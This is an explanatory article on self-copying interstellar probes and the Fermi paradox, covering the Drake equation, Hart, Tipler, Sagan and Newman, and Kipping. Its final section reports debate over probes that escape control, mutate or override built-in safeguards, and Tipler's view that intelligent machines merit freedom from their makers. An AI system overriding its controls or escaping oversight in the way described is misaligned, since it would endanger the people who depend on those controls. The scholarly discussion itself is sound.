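# Von Neumann probes and the Fermi paradox: Tipler, Sagan and Newman, and grabby aliens

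## Messenger probes, self-copying probes and the question "where are they?"

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical interstellar spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local materials at its destination and sends them on to other stars. If a single civilization in the galaxy had launched one early enough, its descendants could have reached every star by now, including the Sun. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler took their absence as evidence that no such civilization exists. His argument drew on John von Neumann's theory of self-copying machines, Ronald Bracewell's proposal for making contact using messenger probes, and Michael Hart's argument about interstellar colonists.

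### The Fermi paradox and the Drake equation

In *Toward Distant Suns*, Heppenheimer (1979) retells a piece of scientific lore in which the physicist Enrico Fermi looked around at a dinner party in 1943 and asked "Where are they?", meaning the extraterrestrials. The more common account places the question at a lunch in 1950. The Fermi paradox now means the conflict between the apparent ease of spreading through the galaxy and the absence of any sign that anyone has. It is a failed expectation rather than a paradox in the logician's sense, and it implies that at least one of the plausible beliefs behind the expectation is wrong.

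Much of the expectation that somebody is out there rests on a formula that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961, as the agenda for a meeting of about a dozen scientists at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations in the Milky Way are sending out signals that we could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* defines the factors this way:

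- R is the number of suitable stars that form each year.
- fp is the share of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets per system with an environment fit for life.
- fl is the share of such planets on which life actually appears.
- fi is the share of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
- fc is the share of civilizations that develop detectable technology.
- L is the number of years, on average, for which they remain detectable.

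Drake compared the calculation to estimating the size of a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six factors give the number of new civilizations each year, and L is how long each one lasts. The Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilization appears each year, which makes N equal to L. Drake arrived at 10,000 civilizations by assuming that each lasts 10,000 years. Other estimates run from one to several million. Since 1995, the discovery of thousands of planets around other stars has narrowed the estimates of fp and, less firmly, ne. The factors for life, intelligence and longevity are still guesses.

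The Drake equation has no term for a civilization that spreads to other stars. People have proposed adding one, but Drake thought the change unnecessary, which is reasonable if the aim is to decide whether to build a radio telescope. The omission is serious for the Fermi paradox, because a civilization that spreads could have left something in our solar system even if it is far away, is not broadcasting, or no longer exists.

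### Von Neumann's universal constructor

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over evolutionary time their descendants have grown more complex. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and a machine that builds another must apparently contain a full plan of the other plus the means to carry it out, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

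Von Neumann (1966) answered with a design in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited from lectures and an unfinished manuscript. The hypothetical machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts: girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld and cut. It has four components.

- The constructor, A, takes a tape of coded instructions for any machine X and assembles X from the parts.
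- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without acting on its contents.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- The tape, written φ(A + B + C), holds the instructions for building A, B and C.

Reproduction begins when C has B duplicate the tape. C then feeds one tape to A, which builds a new A + B + C. C attaches the spare tape to the new machine and releases them. The product is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), the same as the original. Together, A, B and C make up the universal constructor, a machine that can build anything for which it has instructions and materials, including itself.

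The machine uses its tape twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as data to copy. If it only carried out the instructions, its offspring would have no tape and could not reproduce. Writing a description of the tape into the tape would not solve this, because that description would need its own description, and so on without end. Copying avoids the regress because B can duplicate a tape without a description of its contents. The scheme is not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X and only afterwards chose A + B + C as the X. Biologists later found the same arrangement in cells. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA.

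The tape can also describe an extra device, D, which each generation then builds along with the copy. For a spacecraft, D would be the engines and telescopes. A random error in the instructions for D passes to all later copies, whereas an error in the instructions for A, B or C usually stops reproduction. Von Neumann considered this capacity for inherited change part of what separates real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal.

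So machines above some threshold of complexity, which von Neumann guessed at millions of parts, need not build only machines simpler than themselves. This is a result about logic. Von Neumann acknowledged that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also set aside fuel and energy. The historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* adds that the design includes no means of self-repair, and that the first computer implementation of his most detailed version, a pattern on a grid of some 200,000 cells, came only in 1995. A probe would have to build only itself and its equipment, not every possible machine as von Neumann required. But it would need to do far more than his design to make each copy, because it would have to produce its own girders and switches from the ore in asteroids and moons.

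### Bracewell's waiting messenger

Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford, came to probes by considering the difficulties of radio contact. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had suggested that advanced societies might be beaming radio signals at us, and Drake was preparing to listen to two nearby stars. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) doubted that the nearest such society would be so close. If it is 100 light years away, about a thousand likely stars lie within that distance, and we do not know which to listen to. The senders would not know which star to target either. They would have to run a thousand transmitters, each well above a megawatt, for many years, and for nearly all of the Earth's history nobody here could have received the signals.

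Bracewell argued that it would be better to send each of the thousand stars a modest automated craft that draws its power from the star and waits. Such a messenger is now known as a Bracewell probe. Its signal would come from inside our solar system, so it would reach us far stronger than one sent from 100 light years away. We would not need to guess the right star or wavelength, because the probe would pick up our broadcasts and repeat them on the same frequency. To us they would look like echoes delayed by seconds or minutes. If we sent the echo back, the probe would register contact, run some tests and begin its message, possibly with a television picture of a constellation. *Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1980) adds that a nearby probe can hold a conversation without waiting centuries for each reply, and that it need not reveal where its makers live.

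The weakness of messenger probes is that the home society must build a separate one for every likely star within range. If the galaxy holds ten million advanced societies, the nearest is about 100 light years away and a thousand probes are enough. If there are only a thousand societies, Bracewell calculated, the nearest is some 2,000 light years away, and the number of likely stars within that distance rises to ten million. He counted ten billion likely stars in the whole galaxy.

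### Freitas's self-copying probe

A society that sends self-copying probes has to pay for only the first one, however many stars it wants to reach. If each probe makes two copies, the thirty-third generation brings the total past ten billion.

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), Freitas sketched a design for a self-copying probe. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an unmanned ship that would fly past Barnard's star. His version had to stop at its destination, which raised the launch mass from about 54,500 tonnes to 10.7 million, nearly all of it fusion fuel. After travelling for roughly half a century at up to 12% of the speed of light, the probe would enter orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and land a 443-tonne "seed" of robots, refineries and computers.

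The seed would spend its first 500 years growing into a factory of about 346,000 tonnes. Over the next 500 years, the factory would build one complete new probe, while balloon-borne plants extracted helium-3 and deuterium fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Freitas estimated that without the factory, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe. Six memory stores, each holding about nine trillion bits, serve as von Neumann's tape. No store contains a full description of itself, so the computers copy its contents onto a blank one. The factory could then produce another probe every 500 years, and Freitas estimated that exploring the entire galaxy would take about ten million years.

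He also estimated that the self-copying craft would cost about $100 trillion, against $1 trillion for a Daedalus, so it is worth the cost only if it and its descendants report on at least a hundred times as many systems. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, modelled the choice in more detail. For fewer than about a thousand stars, one-shot Bracewell probes return information faster. Beyond about a million stars, self-copying probes do better than even craft that travel from star to star indefinitely.

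Freitas offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, and it should be treated as no more than that. He got the masses by scaling up Daedalus, itself a paper study. The Daedalus plans did not specify materials for about 55% of the probe's mass excluding fuel, so he estimated the composition from what American industry consumed in the 1970s. In the summer of 1980 a study group worked on a less distant version of the problem, a self-replicating factory on the Moon, and published the results in NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982). Von Neumann had already shown that self-replicating machines are logically possible. Freitas's estimates suggest that there is also enough energy and raw material to build one, but not whether an automated factory could make all its own components for centuries without help.

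### Hart's Fact A

Five years earlier, the astronomer Michael Hart had argued that there were no other civilizations in the Galaxy, without relying on self-copying machines. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from an observation he labelled Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He sorted the alternative explanations for this fact into four classes and tried to eliminate each.

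Physical explanations rest on the claim that interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart considered a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light. If a third of the energy from fusing hydrogen ends up as motion, the ship needs 2.14 times its own mass in fuel to reach that speed, so the ship and fuel together have 3.14 times the mass of the ship. Carrying enough fuel to brake as well multiplies the total by 3.14 again, so the ship sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel. This is a lot of fuel, but not an absurd amount. The trip to Sirius would take 88 years. The travellers might spend that time in suspended animation, or their children might complete the trip.

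Temporal explanations hold that other civilizations exist but have not had time to get here. Suppose a civilization settles the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light years, and each colony later sends out expeditions of its own. If the colonies don't pause between voyages, the frontier advances at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If they pause for as long as each voyage takes, the crossing takes twice as long. With pauses ten times as long as the voyages, it takes about seven million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age of some ten billion years. For timing to explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, the first two spacefaring species would have to have arisen at almost the same time in the galaxy's long history.

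Sociological explanations are that other civilizations chose not to come or destroyed themselves first. Hart's main objection was that such an explanation must apply to every civilization at all times, since a single exception would defeat it. A taste for contemplation might have kept the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega at home in 600,000 BC, for example, but it must also have kept them there in 599,000 BC and ever after. This objection is strong if there are ten thousand civilizations but weak if there are only two or three, and Hart allowed that a few stay-at-home societies might exist. He also complained that nobody could test sociological explanations, which is a weaker objection because an untestable explanation can still be true.

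The last class of explanation holds that extraterrestrials came and left. If they first arrived within the past 5,000 years, the coincidence with our own space age is even more remarkable than the one in the timing explanation. If they came 50 million years ago, we still need to explain why nobody has settled here since. Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the galaxy, and that an extensive search for radio messages would probably waste time and money.

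### A messenger, an explorer and a wave of settlers

Hart's argument was about colonists and mentions robots only once, as a possible crew for a ship that might also carry frozen embryos. Later retellings obscure this. An April 2026 overview on the website Centauri Dreams, for example, credits Hart with amplifying the probe concept. Tipler combined Hart's argument about timing with von Neumann's self-copying machine, and the combination is now called the Hart–Tipler argument.

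The difference matters because the absence of each kind of visitor supports a different conclusion. A Bracewell probe is a messenger that cannot copy itself, so there are only as many as its makers build. If none is here, we can probably draw a conclusion only about our own neighbourhood, since Valdes and Freitas reckoned that such a probe would most likely have come from within about a thousand light years. A von Neumann probe is an explorer that copies itself, so its absence would be evidence about the whole galaxy. It need not carry inhabitants or try to make contact, although it could be built to do either. A wave of settlement would bring beings who occupy planets and stay, and Fact A excludes only these visitors. Freitas's self-copying factory would dig a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius on a small moon of a giant planet, so a disused one could exist near Jupiter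 even if there are no extraterrestrials on Earth.

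## Tipler's argument, premise by premise

Hart's colonists might have lost interest in travel, or settled only the worlds that suited them. Tipler replaced them with machines that would go on copying themselves even after their makers had died out. Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a paper that appeared in English in 1980, credited Fermi, Hart and others with the basic idea and complained that few people had appreciated its force. His argument has four premises:

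1. A species that can communicate between the stars will have, within a few centuries at most, rockets at least as good as ours and a universal constructor with human-level intelligence.
2. One probe that succeeds in copying itself is enough to put probes around every star in the galaxy within about 300 million years.
3. In any such species, at least one group will launch a probe.
4. No such probe is in the solar system.

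If all four premises are true, no species of this kind arose in the galaxy more than about 300 million years ago. Tipler then used a statistical argument to conclude that we are the only one there now.

### Rockets and a human-level machine

Tipler borrowed the first premise from the people who search for radio signals, who rely on a principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our development is typical. Without this principle, they would have no reason to expect extraterrestrials to use radio, since an advanced species might never have discovered it. Tipler applied the same principle to the rest of our technology. People had rockets some 600 years before anyone suspected that radio waves existed, so a species with radio telescopes should have rockets too.

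Tipler also assumed that such a species would have a universal constructor as intelligent as a human being, which we did not have but experts of the 1970s expected within a century. He thought our rockets were already good enough to start exploring the galaxy at once, and that we lacked only this machine.

*Physics Today* ran a short version of the paper in April 1981 and printed letters about it the following March. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, welcomed a challenge to Sagan's confidence that civilizations are numerous. Most of the other correspondents attacked the argument. The physicist Jonathan Katz wrote that no existing machine was at all intelligent, or any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. His remark about intelligence is now out of date, but nobody has yet built a machine that turns rock into a copy of itself. The principle of mediocrity is little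 help here, because it only allows us to infer that others have done what we have already done, not what we expect to do.

### One probe is enough

Tipler's probe carries a self-copying machine, a means of braking, and a solar sail or electric engine for moving around at its destination. There it looks for asteroids and comets to use as raw material for its copies. Theories of planet formation predict these around nearly every star, even double stars without planets. After launching the copies, the probe explores the system and reports home. It could also build a space habitat, synthesize fertilized eggs from stored genetic instructions, and have robots raise the children, so the same probes could colonize the galaxy as well as explore it.

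The speed at which the probes spread depends on the distance between neighbouring stars (d), the speed of flight (v) and the time each probe takes to build its successors (t):

rate of spread = d / (d/v + t)

Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light years apart, that probes travel at 0.05c (5% of the speed of light), and that building copies at each star takes 100 years. Each flight also takes 100 years, so the probes advance 5 light years every 200 years and cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 4 million years. A century of building is optimistic, because Freitas's factory would need a thousand years to produce its first copy, but using that figure only lengthens the crossing to 22 million years.

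Tipler also did the calculation for 1970s rockets. If a chemical rocket swings past Jupiter, falls close to the Sun and fires its engine at the nearest point, it can leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003c. At that speed, a flight of 5 light years takes about 17,000 years and crossing the galaxy takes about 300 million, which is still less than 3% of the galaxy's age.

Tipler estimated that a craft driven by nuclear explosions at 0.03c would cost about $3 trillion, roughly the gross national product of the United States at the time, and that a Daedalus able to stop at its destination would cost $140 trillion. Nearly all of this is the cost of fuel. To avoid it, he proposed launching a slow, self-copying probe on a chemical rocket with the plans for a fast probe, which it would use to build and fuel fast probes when it reached the first star. He estimated that each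 slow probe would cost less than $1 billion. Assuming the failure rate of the Daedalus design, launching three would make success almost certain, so exploring the galaxy would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. This estimate excludes most of the cost of inventing the self-copying machine, which Tipler expected a species to develop for other purposes.

### Would anyone launch one?

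Tipler argued that almost any motive for sending radio messages was also a motive for sending probes. Besides the advantages Bracewell had listed, a probe can make itself impossible to overlook. Tipler suggested that, if nothing else worked, it could put a Coca-Cola advertisement a thousand miles long into orbit around the inhabited planet. A probe would also return information from uninhabited systems, whereas the first species to broadcast might wait millions of years for an answer. He added that all living things tend to disperse, and that colonies would protect a species against nuclear war or the death of its star. He thought fear of losing control of the machines was a poor reason not to send them, and he proposed safeguards.

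Tipler also considered that every species might destroy itself or lose interest before it can build a probe. Communicating civilizations would then last no more than about a hundred years. If one appears every ten years, as Sagan optimistically estimated, the galaxy would hold about ten at a time, too far apart and too short-lived to talk to each other.

Drake, in a letter to *Physics Today*, objected to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He argued that the probe would need instruments, engines, fuel for braking, and a mining and materials factory general enough to cope with unpredictable surfaces. He put its minimum mass at hundreds of tons and its cost above that of Apollo or the Space Shuttle. He doubted that anyone would pay that much for something that might or might not produce a result in 100,000 years. He could imagine promoting a mission that paid off in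 about a century, but it would have to travel at about 0.1c. Allowing for losses, that would take some 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. He thought a civilization with such resources would do better to build cities on its oceans, settle its own planetary system, and contact others by radio.

Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, separated the technical criticisms from those about the sociology of extraterrestrials. On the technical side, he agreed that the payload would be about 1,000 tons, but said that the probe would mine small bodies in the outer part of the target system and never land on a planet. A probe that travelled at only 30 kilometres a second and braked at the end would need a launch mass 100,000 times its payload if it left from the Earth's surface, or 10,000 times if it left from the outer solar system. That is 100 million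 or 10 million tons, almost all of it fuel. Tipler used the price of gasoline to estimate a cost of $3 billion to $30 billion per probe.

Tipler said that Drake had overestimated the cost of accelerating a fast probe by a factor of a hundred or more, because the energy would come from thermonuclear explosions rather than the power stations that supply industry. He estimated that a fast probe that could also brake would cost about $100 trillion at the fuel prices of the time. But raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for two centuries, he argued, and if that continued for another 400 years, the price would fall to $100 billion, half the American defence budget for 1982. A civilization spread across its solar system could afford that even more easily.

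This answers Drake's objection about cost better than his objection about delay. At 30 kilometres a second, the nearest star is more than 40,000 years away, and crossing the galaxy takes a billion years instead of 300 million. The fast probe removes most of the wait, but the case that it is affordable assumes that a price trend will continue for twice as long as anyone has observed it. The premise that someone will launch is therefore plausible for civilizations that keep growing richer for centuries after they reach our level, but doubtful for any that stop growing richer near it.

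### The 1/N step

Tipler next used the absence of probes to estimate the maximum number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy. Let p be the chance that a given star system produces a communicating species within about five billion years. Let N be the number of systems at least 300 million years older than that, which leaves time for their probes to reach us. Tipler took N to be about 100 billion. None of these systems sent a probe that is here now, so p is at most about 1/N, or one in 100 billion. Multiplying p by the number of stars in the galaxy, also about 100 billion, gives at most one civilization, which is ours.

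The argument resembles estimating how often a coin lands on its edge after N tosses in which it never has. This gives only an approximate upper bound on p, the probability per toss. If p were 1/N, there would still be a 37% chance of N tosses without an edge landing, and at 3/N the chance would be 5%. An observation selection effect weakens the bound further, because a galaxy that probes had overrun early on might contain no observers.

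John Wilburn, of the US Army Electronic Proving Ground, objected that 1/N is instead the chance of picking the right system at the first attempt if exactly one of the N systems has a civilization. Tipler had therefore assumed that only one system had a civilization and presented that assumption as a result. Wilburn added that 1/N approaches zero as N grows, which seemed unreasonable for the chance of finding a civilization.

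Tipler replied that if his premises hold, we are certain to find any civilization that launches probes, because its probe would already have contacted us. By looking at our own solar system, we have in effect sampled all N systems and found that none produced such a civilization. The more systems that had the opportunity and failed, the lower the success rate must be, so it is reasonable that 1/N shrinks as N grows. Tipler was right about this, and the step is not circular.

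But the absence of probes limits only how often systems produce a successful launch. Wilburn also made this point, and Michael Gerver, a plasma physicist at MIT, quantified it. Gerver could easily believe that the chance of any given species spending $30 billion on a project that produces results in 10,000 years is below one in ten billion, considering how hard it is to get our own species to spend that much on projects that produce results in 10 or 20. In that case every habitable planet in the galaxy could have an intelligent species. Gerver's figure is extreme, since it has to cover every group in every species for as long as the species lasts. Even so, we can't tell from the absence of probes whether civilizations or launches are rare.

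### Is there really no probe here?

N. L. Cohen, who had run a search for extraterrestrial signals, asked in another letter how we know that Frank Tipler exists. Cohen pointed out that very few of the four billion people then alive had met him, and that perhaps nobody had looked hard enough. Tipler had called the absence of probes a fact, but had added a question mark. Tipler reasoned that the chance that the first probe arrived within the past 20 years is about one in a billion. A probe that came much earlier would have found only single-celled life on Earth and had no reason to hide, so its debris should fill the asteroid belt by now. He suggested checking the belt for waste heat from factories.

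A NASA workshop report on signs of extraterrestrial technology (2018) noted that spacecraft images rule out cities and other kilometre-sized structures on the Moon and Mars, although nobody had turned this into a numerical limit. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) records that telescope searches near the Earth in the early 1980s found nothing. These searches cover little of the available space. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) estimated what share of each region we had seen in enough detail to notice a probe 1 to 10 metres across. If we start by giving a region a 50% chance of containing a probe, and a search covering a share s of it finds nothing, the probability that the region is empty rises to 1/(2 − s).

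| Region | Share searched in enough detail | Probability that it holds no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.75 or more |
| Moon | up to 0.5 | up to 0.65 |
| Mars | up to 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | 0.001 or less | 0.5 |

The 0.5 for the asteroid and Kuiper belts is just the starting assumption, because we have learned almost nothing about them at this scale. Coverage of the Moon has improved since 2011, but photographs alone may not reveal a probe. As Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu pointed out, a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder look much alike from orbit. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) still describes most surfaces in the solar system as insufficiently explored, and Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call the Hart–Tipler argument flawed because we have barely looked.

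A single dormant probe is the hardest thing to find, but Tipler's premises predict machines that mine and build. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) asks what traces such activity would leave. Ellery treats a past visit as a testable possibility, but doubts that probes would have filled the asteroid belt with debris. A machine that has to make all its own parts would benefit greatly from wasting nothing, repairing old equipment and recycling its chemicals. The clays left over from processing asteroid rock resemble natural ones, and mining scars would not stand out because many asteroids are already piles of rubble.

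Ellery suggests looking on the Moon, where gravity makes it easier to handle materials and where a probe could find aluminium, silicon, iron and titanium. Starting from one 10-tonne seed, with every factory making two more every six months, thirteen generations would produce 1.5 million factories in six and a half years. Ellery proposes that they would run on nuclear reactors that turn lunar thorium into uranium fuel. The waste would include neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an odd ratio of thorium to either isotope could reveal an ancient reactor. A natural reactor that ran in Gabon 1.8 billion years ago was discovered in a similar way, through an unexpected shortage of uranium-235. Ellery expects the signature to be widespread, but unless the factories ran for a very long time, the evidence would probably be confined to places where waste had piled up. By the paper's own figures, all the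 factories together would burn about 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, less than a billionth of what the lunar crust holds.

The other proposal is that a visiting probe may have buried a gift, such as a universal constructor, among deposits of asteroid metal on the Moon in exchange for the materials it took. Only a species able to mine there would find it. This is much more speculative, since it assumes that a probe would be designed to trade fairly. We would also learn little from an excavation that found nothing.

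A lunar surface without artefacts would rule out only visits recent enough for their traces to survive. Ellery reports that small impacts destroy or bury surface equipment within about 40 to 80 million years on average, though some materials last up to 300 million. The surface therefore preserves evidence from at most about the last 7% of the solar system's history. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that on Earth we would be unlikely to find artefacts more than four million years old. The premise that no probe is here is strong if it means that no machines are at work on the surface of the Earth or the Moon, but weak if it means that none ever came or that none sits idle in the asteroid belt.

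### From the galaxy to the universe

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids the search problem by considering only machines so aggressive that no new observers can arise in the regions they take over. Our own existence is then evidence that none have taken over our region. Tipler had suggested that probes should by now have filled most of the universe, but he never did the calculation with cosmic expansion included, which matters because expansion carries distant galaxies away from slow-moving probes.

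Kipping's model has three parameters: the rate at which each galaxy produces launches (λ), the speed at which the probes spread (u), and the earliest time at which a launch could happen (t₀). The share of galaxies that the probes have taken over by time t is

f = 1 − e^(−X), where X = λ(t − t₀) + (4π/3) λ n ∫ r(t′)³ dt′

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and r(t′) is the distance that probes launched at time t′ have covered by time t, after allowing for expansion. The integral runs over launch times from t₀ to t. The first term of X is the expected number of launches from a given galaxy. The second is the expected number of launches elsewhere that were early enough and close enough to have reached it. X is the expected total, so the chance that there were no such launches is e^(−X), and the remaining fraction of galaxies, 1 − e^(−X), has been taken.

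Kipping sets t₀ at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which assumes that rocky planets formed very early and that technology then took as long to appear as it did on Earth. At 0.1c, probes fill half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million has ever produced a launch. A more cautious start at 7.3 billion years raises the requirement to one in 240,000. Because r is proportional to speed and X depends on the cube of r, probes travelling at nearly the speed of light require only a thousandth as many launches, about one per billion galaxies. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many launches.

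We could live in the unfilled half. Kipping replies that half full is a tipping point, and that slightly different parameters soon fill nearly everything. But Kipping concedes that even in a universe that is 99.9% full, observers could arise only in the gaps, so finding ourselves in one would not be surprising. By that reasoning, we can infer little from our existence alone about how common launches are. A rival approach gives more weight to universes with more observers. If observers and launches become more common together, this approach favours a universe about 63% full, where civilizations arise often but still have room.

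Kipping keeps the model simple by assuming that the launch rate never changes, that the probes spread in perfect spheres without pausing, and that the regions they take never recover. Kipping presents the chosen values as plausible rather than correct, and does not extend the model to the far future, when fewer stars will form. The model also assumes that probes can cross between galaxies. At the density Kipping uses, neighbouring galaxies are typically about 15 million light years apart, so a probe moving at 0.1c would have to be able to copy itself after a 150-million-year flight.

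## Would a prudent civilization refuse to build them?

Tipler's third premise was that somebody would launch a probe. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the planetary scientist William Newman rejected it in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They argued that a wise civilization would never build self-copying probes, because the machines could escape control and threaten everyone, including their makers. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) complains that this reply persuaded later researchers to leave such probes out of their models of galactic exploration.

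Sagan and Newman feared that a mutated probe might attack its home world, or lose the limit on its reproduction and produce descendants that consumed all the matter in the galaxy. They expected other civilizations to destroy any such probes that a reckless civilization released. They also held that living settlers spread too slowly to have reached us, so the absence of colonists needs no special explanation.

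### The arithmetic of runaway copying

Writers usually credit Sagan and Newman with the estimate that runaway probes could turn the whole galaxy into copies of themselves within about two million years. Suppose that a probe has a mass of 1,000 tonnes, or 10⁶ kg, and that the galaxy's stars have the mass of 100 billion Suns, or 2 × 10⁴¹ kg. The number of doublings needed, n, is then

n = log₂(2 × 10⁴¹ / 10⁶) ≈ 117

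Two million years allows 17,000 years for each doubling, which seems long for a machine that can copy itself in a century. At one doubling per century, the machines would need only 11,700 years. But light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so in that time the machines could not reach most of the matter they were supposed to consume.

Exponential growth lasts only while unused material is within reach. Our asteroid belt would run out after about 51 doublings. Once the probes have used up the material around one star, they have to travel, and their numbers can grow no faster than the number of stars they have reached. That number rises at first with the cube of time, and later with the square because the galaxy is a thin disc. In two million years, Tipler's fast probes would spread about 50,000 light years, enough to reach the galaxy's edge from its centre, while his slow ones would spread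 only 600.

The estimate is therefore reasonable for fast probes and far too short for slow ones. It also exaggerates the damage, because nearly all the mass is hydrogen and helium inside stars, which would be poor building material. But losing every asteroid, moon and rocky planet would be bad enough, and even slow probes could cause that in a small part of the galaxy's history.

### Settlement as diffusion

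In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), the report version of a paper they published in 1981, Newman and Sagan had already used the limits of exponential growth to argue against Hart. They considered a population growing at 2% a year and expanding at the speed of light. Within 500 years, it would crowd every habitable planet out to about 160 light years as densely as the Earth, and its growth would then have to slow. They concluded that any lasting civilization must keep its population nearly steady, so it would feel little pressure to emigrate.

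They modelled settlement as diffusion, the process by which a gas spreads through a room or muskrats spread across a landscape. Worlds in the interior are full and have full neighbours, and they can spare few resources for starships. Only worlds on the frontier send out colonists. The frontier advances at a speed of roughly

v ≈ √(Dγ)

where γ is the rate of population growth. D, the diffusion coefficient, rises with the share of people who emigrate each year and with the square of the distance between habitable worlds. Newman and Sagan set growth at 0.01% a year and put habitable worlds about 10 light years apart. For emigration, they imagined a world like the Earth launching one ship of 10,000 people each century.

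The frontier then moves about three millionths of a light year per year, slower than the Voyager spacecraft, and would need some 30 billion years to cross the galaxy. Faster ships would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from waiting for each colony to grow. Even if the galaxy held a million civilizations, the nearest would have to keep colonizing for about 33 million years to reach us, and would settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. With no population growth, reaching us would take 13 billion years.

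Newman and Sagan called these results insensitive to their assumptions, but the range of plausible assumptions is very wide. If people emigrated at the rate Europeans moved to North America in the eighteenth century, and colonies were about 100 light years apart, the estimate would fall from 33 million years to roughly 100,000.

More importantly, the model has little bearing on probes. A probe does not need a planet to fill up with people before it copies itself, and it can use asteroids around a star with no habitable world. Wiley adds that if the colonists were themselves computer minds, they could travel in the probes and settle the galaxy just as fast. Sagan and Newman therefore needed a different argument to explain why there are no machines here, even if diffusion explains the absence of settlers.

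### Tipler's safeguards and Benford's warning

Tipler had anticipated the fear of runaway probes in his 1980 paper and suggested ways to prevent or stop them. The builders could integrate the control program so tightly with the other software that a copy without it would not work. He compared this to the restrictions that biologists had placed on genetically engineered cells. Alternatively, the probes could set up colonies of the builders' species, and the colonists would destroy any runaway probes.

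The builders could also accept the loss of control. Tipler argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would be a person made of metal, and that a civilization that kept extending rights to more of its members would eventually recognize the machine's right to freedom. A civilization that remained racist would probably not regard flesh-and-blood aliens as people either. It might avoid contact with them, but it might also send machines to destroy them or to claim the galaxy before they did.

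Accepting the machines as persons might reassure their makers, but it would not protect a neighbouring species whose planets the machines wanted. Colonies could destroy stray machines only where colonies existed. The built-in control program is the most promising of the three proposals, because every copy would carry it.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, doubted that it would hold. In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, he wrote that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines and that no template could guarantee perfect copying. The machines' motives might change, and they might compete with their makers for raw materials. One might return, deranged, and destroy the biosphere of the home planet. Benford reasoned that a society able to plan a thousand-year research programme would foresee these dangers. If it launched any machines at all, it would keep them within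 a few hundred parsecs of home. It could use radio to look for other societies without endangering the resources of the whole galaxy.

Benford thought the galaxy might hold thousands of these "spheres of self-interest" without much overlap. If each sphere has a radius of 300 parsecs, or about 1,000 light years, about 2,500 of them would have the same total area as the galaxy's disc. With thousands of spheres, we would probably be living inside one, and its probes should be here. Keeping the machines close to home therefore explains their absence only if the societies that launch them are much rarer than he thought.

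### Memory chips and cancer

Wiley defends the built-in safeguard by comparing it to computer memory. Memory chips leak electric charge, so a computer has to rewrite every bit many times a second, yet uncorrected errors are extremely rare. A probe could run a similar check on each copy of its program and scrap any that failed. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, adds that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as the designers want, though they take extra memory. The Golay code, for example, stores 12 bits of data as 23 and can recover them even if any three of the 23 flip. Designers can't guarantee perfect copying, as Benford argued, but they can make errors in the stored program very unlikely.

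The other comparison is with cancer. A human body goes through about ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, whereas probes could explore the galaxy with about 100 billion copies, one for each star. Wiley calculates that if copying a probe were as risky as dividing a cell, the chance of a runaway during the whole exploration would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's chance of cancer. He expects deliberate engineering to do much better than evolution.

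Neither comparison settles the matter. Error correction protects a program from accidental changes, but it also preserves a designer's mistakes and does not stop an intelligent machine from deciding to do something else. Ellery suggests storing the controls in read-only form so that the probe cannot learn to override them, but also says that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar planetary systems, which implies learning or evolution. Wiley thinks we should dismiss any danger that we can't imagine arising among wise human explorers. This is not very reassuring, because human settlers have often turned against the governments that sent them.

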